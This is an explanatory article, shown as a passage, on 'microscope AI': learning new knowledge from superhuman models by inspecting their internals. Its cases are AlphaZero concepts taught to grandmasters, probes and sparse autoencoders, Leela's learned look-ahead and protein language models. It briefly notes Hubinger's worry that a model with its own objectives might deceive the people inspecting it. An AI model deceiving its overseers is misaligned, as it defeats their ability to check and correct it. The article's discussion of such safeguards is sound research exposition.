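# Learning what a superhuman AI model knows by inspecting its internals

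## The proposal: read the model instead of asking it

Microscope AI is a proposal to use an AI model as an instrument for learning about the world. Researchers train a model to predict some body of data, then examine its inner workings to see what it has learned. People, rather than the model, then act on that knowledge. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models. The proposal matters most for models that outperform human experts, which may hold knowledge that people lack.

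AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows a position in which most players would keep attacking on the king's side and capture with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays a quiet queen move to its own back rank and begins regrouping its pieces on the opposite side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Anyone with access to the program can get that move and a number estimating who is winning, but neither explains the plan. The gap between people and AI is wider in biology. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that people cannot predict a protein's structure from its sequence at all, while AI models can.

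However, superhuman performance does not prove that a model contains anything new to people. A pocket calculator does long division faster than anyone, but it contains no arithmetic that mathematicians don't already know. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They set aside computing power and look for the other two. They call human knowledge H and machine knowledge M, and their target is M − H, or machine-unique knowledge. In their view, most interpretability research has stayed within the overlap of M and H, searching models for concepts that people already had.

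### Agents, oracles and microscopes

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world towards a goal. An oracle only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. People learn from a microscope AI by inspecting its internals, so its output need not be useful. A single chess network could fill all three roles. Its owner could enter it in a tournament, ask it for the best move in a difficult position, or study its internals to learn why the regrouping works and then play better chess without it.

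The name comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, relays a comparison Olah likes to use, but warns that the whole post is Hubinger's interpretation and may not match what Olah believes. Google Translate is an oracle, in that a user types in a sentence and gets a translation. To translate well, its network must have learned a great deal about how languages work, but any single translation reveals almost none of it. A microscope version would be an interface to all of that knowledge. A linguist might use it to see which shades of meaning the network distinguishes, including some that no grammar book records.

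In microscope AI, the model is an instrument for studying whatever the data describe. *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025) uses "microscope" differently, for tools that study a language model itself by tracing its internal computations.

### From an essay on visualization to a safety proposal

Olah had published the underlying idea four years before Hubinger's post, in *Visualizing Representations* (2015). Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers, often hundreds of them. Olah flattened these lists into two-dimensional maps with a method that keeps similar items close together. One map showed that a network that translated English into French grouped sentences mainly by their first word. Olah also learned something about Wikipedia itself from a map of a sample of its articles, which had a surprisingly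 large region for sports. He put this down to the separate articles that athletes, teams, stadiums and tournaments tend to get.

The essay's best example of learning about the world concerns words. Some networks represent each word as a point in a space of a couple of hundred dimensions, and directions in that space carry meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen":

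woman − man ≈ queen − king

Olah took such a direction and looked for the words lying furthest along it. He found words about the military, leadership and sport at the masculine end, and words about reproduction, romance and healthcare at the feminine end. He read this as evidence about the culture that had produced the text and suggested that sociologists might use the method. He added that the results depend heavily on the text used for training. He compared the approach to a telescope, writing that "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". He called the Wikipedia map a proof of concept and doubted that it was very useful.

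Hubinger's 2019 post used this observation to propose an alternative to building agents. Developers would train a predictive model, inspect it, and use what they learned to guide their actions, "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". According to the post, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents but had not quite given up on the idea.

A year later Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gave the proposal its most exact form, in two steps:

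1. Train a predictive model on the data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimization.
2. Use interpretability tools to work out what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

Optimization here means an internal search for whatever best serves some objective. The check is a safety measure, because a model that pursues its own objectives might come to deceive the people inspecting it. The 2020 version also drops the automated option, leaving only human decision-making.

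Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows whether the check makes sense. A good enough world model should be able to give the best action for an agent in a given situation. To do so, it presumably has to work out that action, which looks a lot like optimization. For example, a network trained only to predict the next move in grandmaster games has no goal of winning, but to predict well it has to find strong moves somehow. A "pure" world model would have to rule out such questions, estimate the answers without any search, or come with some other assurance that its search is harmless. Even if modeling and optimizing are distinct in theory, researchers would still need to be able to tell them apart in practice with the available tools.

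AlphaZero would fail the check for optimization, because it picks its moves by an explicit search through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. Even so, Sharkey and colleagues list the work on AlphaZero as an example of microscope AI. Their 2025 review restates the aim as training a network to model a data set and then using interpretability techniques to learn about any predictors it has found, possibly new ones. This definition includes no test for optimization. Microscope AI began as a substitute for agents and has become a method of scientific discovery, and researchers who use the term in this looser sense study what a model has learned without first asking whether it is safe to study.

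The scientific case for reading models starts with the limits of conventional statistical methods, which depend on human assumptions, usually look for linear relationships, and cannot cope with very large collections of mixed data. Neural networks can handle such data, but until recently nobody could read the patterns they found. Sharkey and colleagues mention a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, which researchers used to study how facial features affect judgments, and another that pointed to previously unknown features of the shape of immune cells. They also argue that when an AI outperforms human-designed tools in some science, its performance suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not know. This is not conclusive, because computing power alone can produce the same advantage. Few scientists can try the method themselves, because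 it takes skill in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied.

Olah has since discussed microscope AI himself, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared it with agents and oracles, said it was probably harder to achieve than either, and called it "really beautiful". He worried about a future in which AI is safe and people live happily in a world they no longer understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), is the newest restatement of the idea. In addition to auditing and control, it presents interpretability as a way to learn from a model, which may have settled on solutions that its developers could not have anticipated.

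### The tools for looking inside

The method starts from activations, the numbers that a network computes at its internal layers for a given input. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the example of an image classifier, in which one neuron may respond to a dog's ear and a neuron in an earlier layer to a vertical line. Together, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, h, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. The network's representation of the input is the way this point encodes information about it.

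Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for directions in the space instead of reading single neurons. A direction that stands for one concept, such as Olah's step from "man" to "woman", is called a concept vector. This approach assumes that the network encodes concepts as straight lines. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and accept that they may miss concepts that a network stores in a more complex way.

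#### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations carry the information that a photograph contains a dog. She collects a few thousand photographs, labels each one "dog" or "no dog", runs them through the network and records h for each. She then fits a simple classifier, a linear probe, which computes the score

w · h + b

and predicts "dog" when the score is positive. Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the probe does well on photographs that it has not seen before, the information is present in the activations, and w is a concept vector for "dog".

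A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe on a translation network might recover the length of the English sentence from the network's activations even if no later layer used it. The probe finds a correlation between activations and labels, but it doesn't show whether that part of the activations affects the output. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses.

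The need for labels also limits probes as a tool for microscope AI. People have to write the labels, so a probe can find only concepts that people already have and can define well enough to sort examples by. Probes therefore work well for the overlap between M and H but poorly for machine-unique knowledge.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It works in two stages. An encoder turns the activations h into a code z:

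z = σ(Wh + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and σ is a simple function that, in the commonest version, sets negative values to zero. The code has one entry for each item in the dictionary, typically many times more entries than h has, and nearly all of them should be zero for any one input. That is what "sparse" means. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the code:

ĥ = Dz

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and each such direction is a feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss as small as possible on average over many inputs:

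loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. In the second term, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the code, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that sum.

A toy example shows why the penalty leads to short descriptions. Suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). One code rebuilds h exactly using 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, so its entries add up to 2.8. Another rebuilds h exactly using only the third feature, with an entry of 2. The second code has a smaller penalty, so training favors describing h with one feature instead of two.

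In the same example, the penalty shrinks the third feature even though it is plainly present. If the code uses an amount a of that feature, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2, a little below the true value of 2. Barez and colleagues describe several variants of the SAE that avoid this defect; one keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. They also explain why trainers usually fix the length of each column of D. Otherwise, the SAE could make every entry of z tiny and every column of D enormous, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of features in use.

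An SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for, so it suits the search for machine-unique knowledge. But the features have no labels, so researchers or language models have to interpret each one by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. People tend to see their own concepts in these inputs. In a study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in a language model depending on which text collection the examples came from.

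The dictionary also leaves out some information that the model uses, and the SAE can't help anyone read that information. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

#### Attribution and intervention

Attribution estimates how much each input, or each internal feature, contributed to a given output. For example, some image classifiers recognize a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it up. A good attribution map would highlight the fingers, and a researcher would immediately see that something was odd. Researchers can compute attributions by deleting parts of the input and measuring how the output changes, but an image with a hole in it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond strangely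 for that reason alone. They can also calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part. This takes little compute, but it approximates a curved function with a straight line, and some methods of this type have produced maps that did not depend on the model. Even a correct map shows only which inputs mattered, not what the network did with them.

Intervention means changing an activation to see whether the output changes as predicted. Sharkey and colleagues give an example with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the model on the Italy prompt and copies some of the activations into its run on the France prompt. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, those activations carry the difference between the two countries, and the model uses them. The test cannot locate activations that play the same role in both prompts, such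 as those that make the answer a city.

Intervention can also strengthen a probe's finding. If pushing the activations along the direction w makes a classifier more likely to answer "dog", the direction affects the output as well as correlating with the label. This evidence bears on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really computes.

### Four questions for every case

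A faithful explanation of a model can still fall short of what the proposal promises. The fish classifier does compute its answer from fingers, but it has learned a pattern that holds in anglers' photographs and not for fish in general, and more work on its internals would not correct the mistake. Interpretability tools alone therefore cannot settle whether what a model has learned is true of the world.

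A sociologist would hardly be surprised that English texts associate men with armies. Finding a familiar concept inside a model is a useful test of the tools, because people know what the answer should look like, but it adds nothing to human knowledge. Schut and colleagues try to find new concepts by keeping only those that carry information absent from human games.

People can learn a lot from a strong model by watching it. Two chess writers who went through AlphaZero's games by hand noticed how often it advances on the edges of the board, without access to its activations. To determine whether the internals supplied something the outputs could not, researchers have to compare an interpretability result with what a patient observer, or someone who could question the model, would have found anyway.

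Testing a claim read from a model's internals is fairly easy in chess, where one can play the position out. In medicine or biology, it may take a laboratory experiment or a new group of patients, and the claim remains a hypothesis until someone has done that work.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they count something as knowledge only if it can be passed on to another agent and help that agent with a task. In Hubinger's version, the other agent is a person making a decision. A direction in activation space doesn't help her if no person can learn to apply it, even if it predicts very well.

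## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to test the proposal because centuries of games and books give a fair estimate of what people know about it. Researchers first had to check that their tools could find familiar chess knowledge in a model before using them to look for anything new. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did this by applying linear probes to AlphaZero, which had been trained without any human games. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

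AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then applies the network repeatedly to explore continuations, mostly those that look promising. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

The researchers defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, already contained functions for concepts such as king safety and piece mobility, and the team wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained a separate probe at every layer of the network, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this on copies of the network saved at different stages of training, so they could see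 both where in the network a concept appeared and when AlphaZero had learned it.

AlphaZero found a good deal of human chess by itself. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, but well on the trained one. Accuracy often stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, it was higher in deeper layers, rising quickly up to about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks and then levelling off. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position using only how many of each piece the two sides had. The weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

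The later layers were harder to interpret. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats improved as AlphaZero trained, then got worse as it became stronger still. The team also split the activations into components without using labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for human concepts such as control of the center were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones.

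Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. Falling probe accuracy is consistent with that, but the network could also compute threats halfway through, use the result, and then drop it because the last layers only have to pick a move. McGrath and colleagues left both explanations open for AlphaZero, whose later blocks might be selecting moves or computing something outside the list of human concepts.

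They also found that some of AlphaZero's strong preferences depended on the training run. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and many experts consider them equally good. The team trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favored the other reply almost as strongly. Someone who studied only one network could therefore mistake its preference for one that AlphaZero always learns.

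The paper ends with the question of whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Five of its authors then joined Lisa Schut to try.

### Finding a concept without a label

The probes had covered only concepts that people already had, whereas Schut and colleagues looked for M − H, the knowledge unique to the machine. People can't label examples of a concept that nobody has, so the team used AlphaZero's preferences as the source of labels. Their preprint came out in 2023, and the journal version is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

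The researchers started with two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The researchers kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions' networks preferred different moves. The two versions must differ in what AlphaZero learned late in training, so these positions were likely to involve complex ideas.

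In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the line that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with a line that the search had rated lower or visited less often. If the two lines were about equally good, they threw the pair away, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They then ran the positions along both lines through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Call these z⁺ₜ for the position at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for the position at the same step of the rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

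minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the rejected one at each step. If a player is trying to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. As in a sparse autoencoder, keeping ‖v‖₁ small favors vectors with few nonzero entries. This implements the team's idea that a concept is a unit of knowledge with everything irrelevant removed.

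A layer with two activations and a single step is enough to show how this works. Suppose the difference z⁺ − z⁻ is (2, −1), and v has to score the chosen line higher by a margin of at least 1. The condition becomes

2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

The vector (0, −1) satisfies the constraint with absolute weights that sum to 1, and (0.4, −0.2) satisfies it with a sum of 0.6. The solution with the smallest sum is (0.5, 0), at 0.5. It puts no weight on the second activation because the same amount of weight on the first produces twice as much separation.

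The margin of 1 was added to make the example work and is not in the condition printed in the paper. Without a margin, v = 0 satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero. Any working version of the method has to exclude that solution, whether with a margin or by fixing the size of v.

A single pair of lines constrains v only weakly, because it gives just one inequality per step and the layer that supplied many of the concepts has 16,384 activations. The team therefore added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves, and each of these rules out more vectors. Even so, many of the resulting vectors represented familiar concepts or fitted only the position they came from.

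### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

To remove these, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. They collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the same v separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They used an earlier copy of AlphaZero's network as the student, choosing the latest one that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

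After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could match the final network's moves as often as a version of AlphaZero trained for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

However, the students trained on prototypes also did better than the others on random positions. The prototypes were good chess training in general, so a student's progress doesn't prove that v isolated a single idea.

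This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper ties this figure to the requirement for a student with less than 20% agreement, so many concepts may have been removed before any teaching began. The figure therefore doesn't show that almost everything in AlphaZero is impossible to teach.

The other filter was for novelty. The team passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered, a number called the rank. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The raw positions showed no such gap (728 against 730), so the difference doesn't simply reflect more varied positions on the board. It suggests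 that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, although it doesn't measure the number of concepts.

The team scored each vector's novelty by rebuilding it as closely as possible from the main directions in the human games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. Suppose v is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The closest rebuild from the human direction is (3, 0), which misses v by a distance of 4, while five times AlphaZero's direction gives v exactly. The novelty score is the error from the human directions minus the error from AlphaZero's, which is 4 here, so this vector would count as new. A real concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions the team tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had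 survived the first one, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty score is computed entirely from AlphaZero's activations. Human knowledge enters only through the network's representations of positions from grandmasters' games. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to play it, because strong opponents see it coming and avoid it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may tilt the comparison in favor of novelty. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure to avoid subjective arguments about whether an idea is new, and because describing an idea in words would make it sound like an old one. But the score cannot establish that no player had the idea, so they needed to ask some players.

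### Four world champions try the puzzles

The team recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases, and no two players received the same set of concepts. In the first phase, the players tried to find the best continuation in positions they had not seen. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what any concept was supposed to be.

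| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 38% to 44% |

The journal version prints the last result as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the 6% gain it gives and the 44% that Schut and colleagues reported in the preprint. Overall, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

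On one of the concepts where scores improved, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the puzzles he had missed, he put his bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the center. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so the only difference is the position of Black's pawn. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. It then continues developing its pieces and stands better because the pawn move has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

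The other published puzzle for this concept begins with a quiet queen move. Five moves later, White offers the pawn in front of its king to open up the position. The grandmaster understood the queen move and explained several of its points, but called the pawn advance "not natural".

It isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a way of improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admit this may not capture it. They also drew a graph linking v to concepts that already had names. The strongest clues they discuss are "space", meaning roughly the room a player controls, and "recapture". Both are themes in a great many chess games, so the graph shows what the concept is related to but doesn't identify it.

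The preprint also shows a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. AlphaZero's answers to the two example puzzles are pawn advances on opposite sides of the board, one to g4 and one to a4. A player who sees only the moves has little reason to suspect that they illustrate the same concept.

### How strong is the evidence?

Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and the results don't support much more than that. If the first grandmaster's five correct answers were randomly distributed among his 24 puzzles, the chance of all five falling in the last phase would be about 1 in 54. The other three players' gains are small enough to arise by chance quite often.

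The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, which shows 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts. The standard error is harder to reproduce, because with eight concepts up, three unchanged, two down and a total gain of 11, the ordinary standard error across concepts is at least about 0.32. The team may have calculated it another way. At 0.32, the gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, but that calculation treats the concepts as independent, although each player supplied three or four of them.

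A bigger problem is that there was no control group. By the third phase, the players had studied a dozen or more of AlphaZero's strangest plans and knew that the natural move was often wrong, which alone could have raised their scores. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players of this caliber routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are harder to prime than weaker players. That is reasonable, but a control group would test this more directly. Another set of grandmasters could study equally difficult AlphaZero positions chosen without using any vectors. If they improved just as much, the concepts would have contributed nothing to the lesson.

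This matters because the prototypes also helped the student networks on random positions, so part of what the prototypes taught was general. The same could be true of people.

The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. That standard is sensible when the program is so much stronger than the person, but it measures agreement with AlphaZero, not the quality of the move. A position may have a second good move, and even superhuman programs make mistakes, as some startling errors by Go programs have shown. Agreeing with AlphaZero also doesn't necessarily win more games against people, because AlphaZero learned to play the best move on the board, while a human champion also considers an opponent's limited time and energy.

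The grandmasters studied positions and AlphaZero's moves, as players have always done with engines, and never saw a vector or an activation. The team used inspection to choose and group the positions, but the grandmasters learned from the model's outputs. Inspection could still have helped, since choosing good examples is a large part of a chess coach's work. Measuring how much it added would require comparing the team's puzzles with puzzles chosen by a simpler method, such as taking all the positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagree. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how human Go players improved by studying the moves of superhuman programs without help from interpretability.

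Outsiders cannot easily run such a comparison. The team published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy, and AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study.

### How much chess is in the network?

Another difficulty is that AlphaZero's ideas may come from its search rather than its network. Schut and colleagues wanted to set aside the strength that comes from computing power, but they took their chosen lines from the search. The queen sacrifice might reflect something the network has learned about exposed kings, or the search might have found it by trying thousands of continuations. If the search alone produced it, the activations would contain little for people to read.

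The teachability test suggests that the network holds at least some of the knowledge, because the student learned from the final network's move probabilities, without search, and improved on positions it had not seen. Other evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design as AlphaZero, whose internals outside researchers can inspect.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with its search switched off. The network processes a position once and outputs a move. It might use rules of thumb, such as favoring knight moves that attack two pieces at once, or it might work out what will happen a few moves later. To find out which, the team collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version of it did not. Each had only one winning first move. In one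 puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

This version of Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter the activations for one square at a time. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and chose changes that affected the full network's answer but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran the full network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed position. In the example, if the network has looked ahead to the checkmate, replacing the activations for h4 should harm its answer unusually badly, even though the rook won't get there until White's next turn.

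At layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where White's second move would land cut the odds of the right answer by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the square of the first move and the square the team had altered, every other square had less than a third of this effect on the scale the team used.

They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, sharply lowered the odds of the right move in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe could also predict White's move after the current one with 92% accuracy. A probe on an untrained copy of the network reached 15%, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

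This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it includes interventions that changed the network's choice. It applies to difficult tactical puzzles, and the team do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also did not test whether it compares different lines, as a search would. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions. McGrath and colleagues had already seen a hint of look-ahead in AlphaZero. Their probe for Stockfish's score made some of its largest errors in positions where a queen was about to be captured in an exchange, as if the network had already accounted for this.

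So some of what looks like search happens inside the network. No person can match the network combined with search, but the network alone is not clearly superhuman. Jenner and colleagues give Leela's network a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, a popular chess website, and Lomasov and colleagues cite 2750 for the network they studied. Strong human players reach these ratings. The second network falls to somewhere near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so much of its skill seems to depend on familiar arrangements.

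This weakens one argument for microscope AI in chess. Superhuman play is a reason to expect superhuman knowledge somewhere in the system, but here the part that researchers can read may be no better than a grandmaster. That part could still contain knowledge that grandmasters lack. A network that misses simple tactics may judge long-term plans better than any person, and its overall rating would not show this.

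#### Answers that the network finds and then drops

A later study of the same Leela network gives an unusually clear example of internals that contain more than the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations at each layer directly to the network's output stage, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped there. They then ran a tournament between these shortened networks. Without its last three layers, the 15-layer network was rated 1117. The complete network was rated 2268, so more than half of the improvement from the first layer to the last came in the final three.

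But the last layers also sometimes make the network's choice of move worse. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final output did not. Most of the winning moves involved sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. In nearly half of the puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

The team repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and got similar results, so the network was still computing the winning line. They suspected that the later layers had a general bias toward safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they shifted the activations away from that bias, the network played the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

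In the forgotten puzzles, a person could find the correct move by reading the network's middle layers, even though the network chose a different one. This is close to the goal of the microscope proposal. But a user could usually have found the mistake without reading the layers, by trying both moves and comparing the network's estimates of who is winning. In 97% of these puzzles, the estimate was better after the correct move than after the network's own choice. Reading the layers also explained why the mistake happened, which comparing the estimates could not do.

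Researchers have begun to study weaker play in the same way. Maia-3 is a network that imitates human players at a skill level the user can set. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a higher setting draws on deeper layers, although the network's weights stay the same. Human players also plan further ahead as they improve. A network like this might one day help coaches of players well below world-champion level see what stronger players do differently.

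### Other ways to find the lesson

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reuses Schut and colleagues' comparison of a good line with a worse one, and their idea of a concept that shows only over a sequence of positions. It looks for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, which find many features at once, whereas the original method had to solve a new problem for every vector.

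Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, explain moves without using any activations. They give a language model the continuations that follow two different moves and have it identify properties that appear in only one. In a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, for instance, Anand pushed one pawn where Stockfish preferred pushing another, and the method explains the difference in ordinary language. Press and Golubev score an explanation by testing whether the pattern it describes carries over to new positions. Language models scored surprisingly badly when asked directly for explanations, often relying on superficial features of the board. Comparing continuations nearly tripled their average score, and the method also worked in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment.

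Their method gives a description of the idea in words, which the grandmasters never had. But it can only find patterns that a language model can put into words, so it may miss the kind of concept Schut and colleagues were looking for. Nobody has yet compared how much players learn from lessons drawn from a network's activations with how much other players learn from lessons drawn from its moves.

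## Protein and genome models: features that match biology, and features nobody can name

Grandmasters could interpret AlphaZero's moves because they already knew chess. The output of a protein language model is much harder to interpret. The model is a neural network trained on protein sequences, and it outputs probabilities for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use such models to predict how proteins fold and how mutations affect them. But nobody can ask one to explain a prediction, because its training data contain no human language. To find out what it has learned, people have to study its predictions or inspect its internals.

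### Learning biology by filling in blanks

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, each with its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. ESM, a widely used series of protein language models, learns from a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* sets out. The training program hides some letters at random, and the model gives a probability to each amino acid at every hidden position. Training then reduces this loss:

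loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | visible letters)

The sum runs over the hidden positions, and xᵢ is the correct amino acid at position i. A model that has learned nothing gives every amino acid a probability of 1/20, so each hidden amino acid adds about 3.0 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If the model has learned that a position is almost always histidine (H) and gives H a probability of 90%, a hidden H there adds only about 0.1.

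The exercise includes no information about shape or function, but both influence which letters appear. An enzyme often stops working if a mutation changes an amino acid at its active site, so evolution keeps that part of the sequence nearly constant. A model that recognizes active sites can guess hidden letters there more accurately. Shape matters partly because it brings distant amino acids together. Suppose two amino acids lie far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds, and they have opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one charge may do little harm if a second mutation reverses the other. The two positions then tend to change together across many species, so a model can use either letter to predict the other. Biologists call this pattern coevolution.

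In the components of protein models that pass information between positions, up to 63% of the strongest connections link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review that reports these figures, warns that the correlation doesn't prove that a model uses structure to make its predictions.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, argued that ESM-2, a later model in the series, predicts which amino acids touch from stored fragments rather than from something like the physics of folding. They concluded that it stores common motifs, which are short recurring patterns of amino acids, along with the contacts between them. Older statistical methods estimated the same kind of correlation directly.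 The team used a calculation called the categorical Jacobian, which replaces each letter of a protein with every alternative in turn and records how the model's predictions change at every position. For a protein of 100 amino acids, this gives 100 × 20 × 100 × 20, or four million, numbers, and large values show which positions the model treats as linked. The team also examined which stretches of the sequence the model needed as input to recover a contact between two amino acids.

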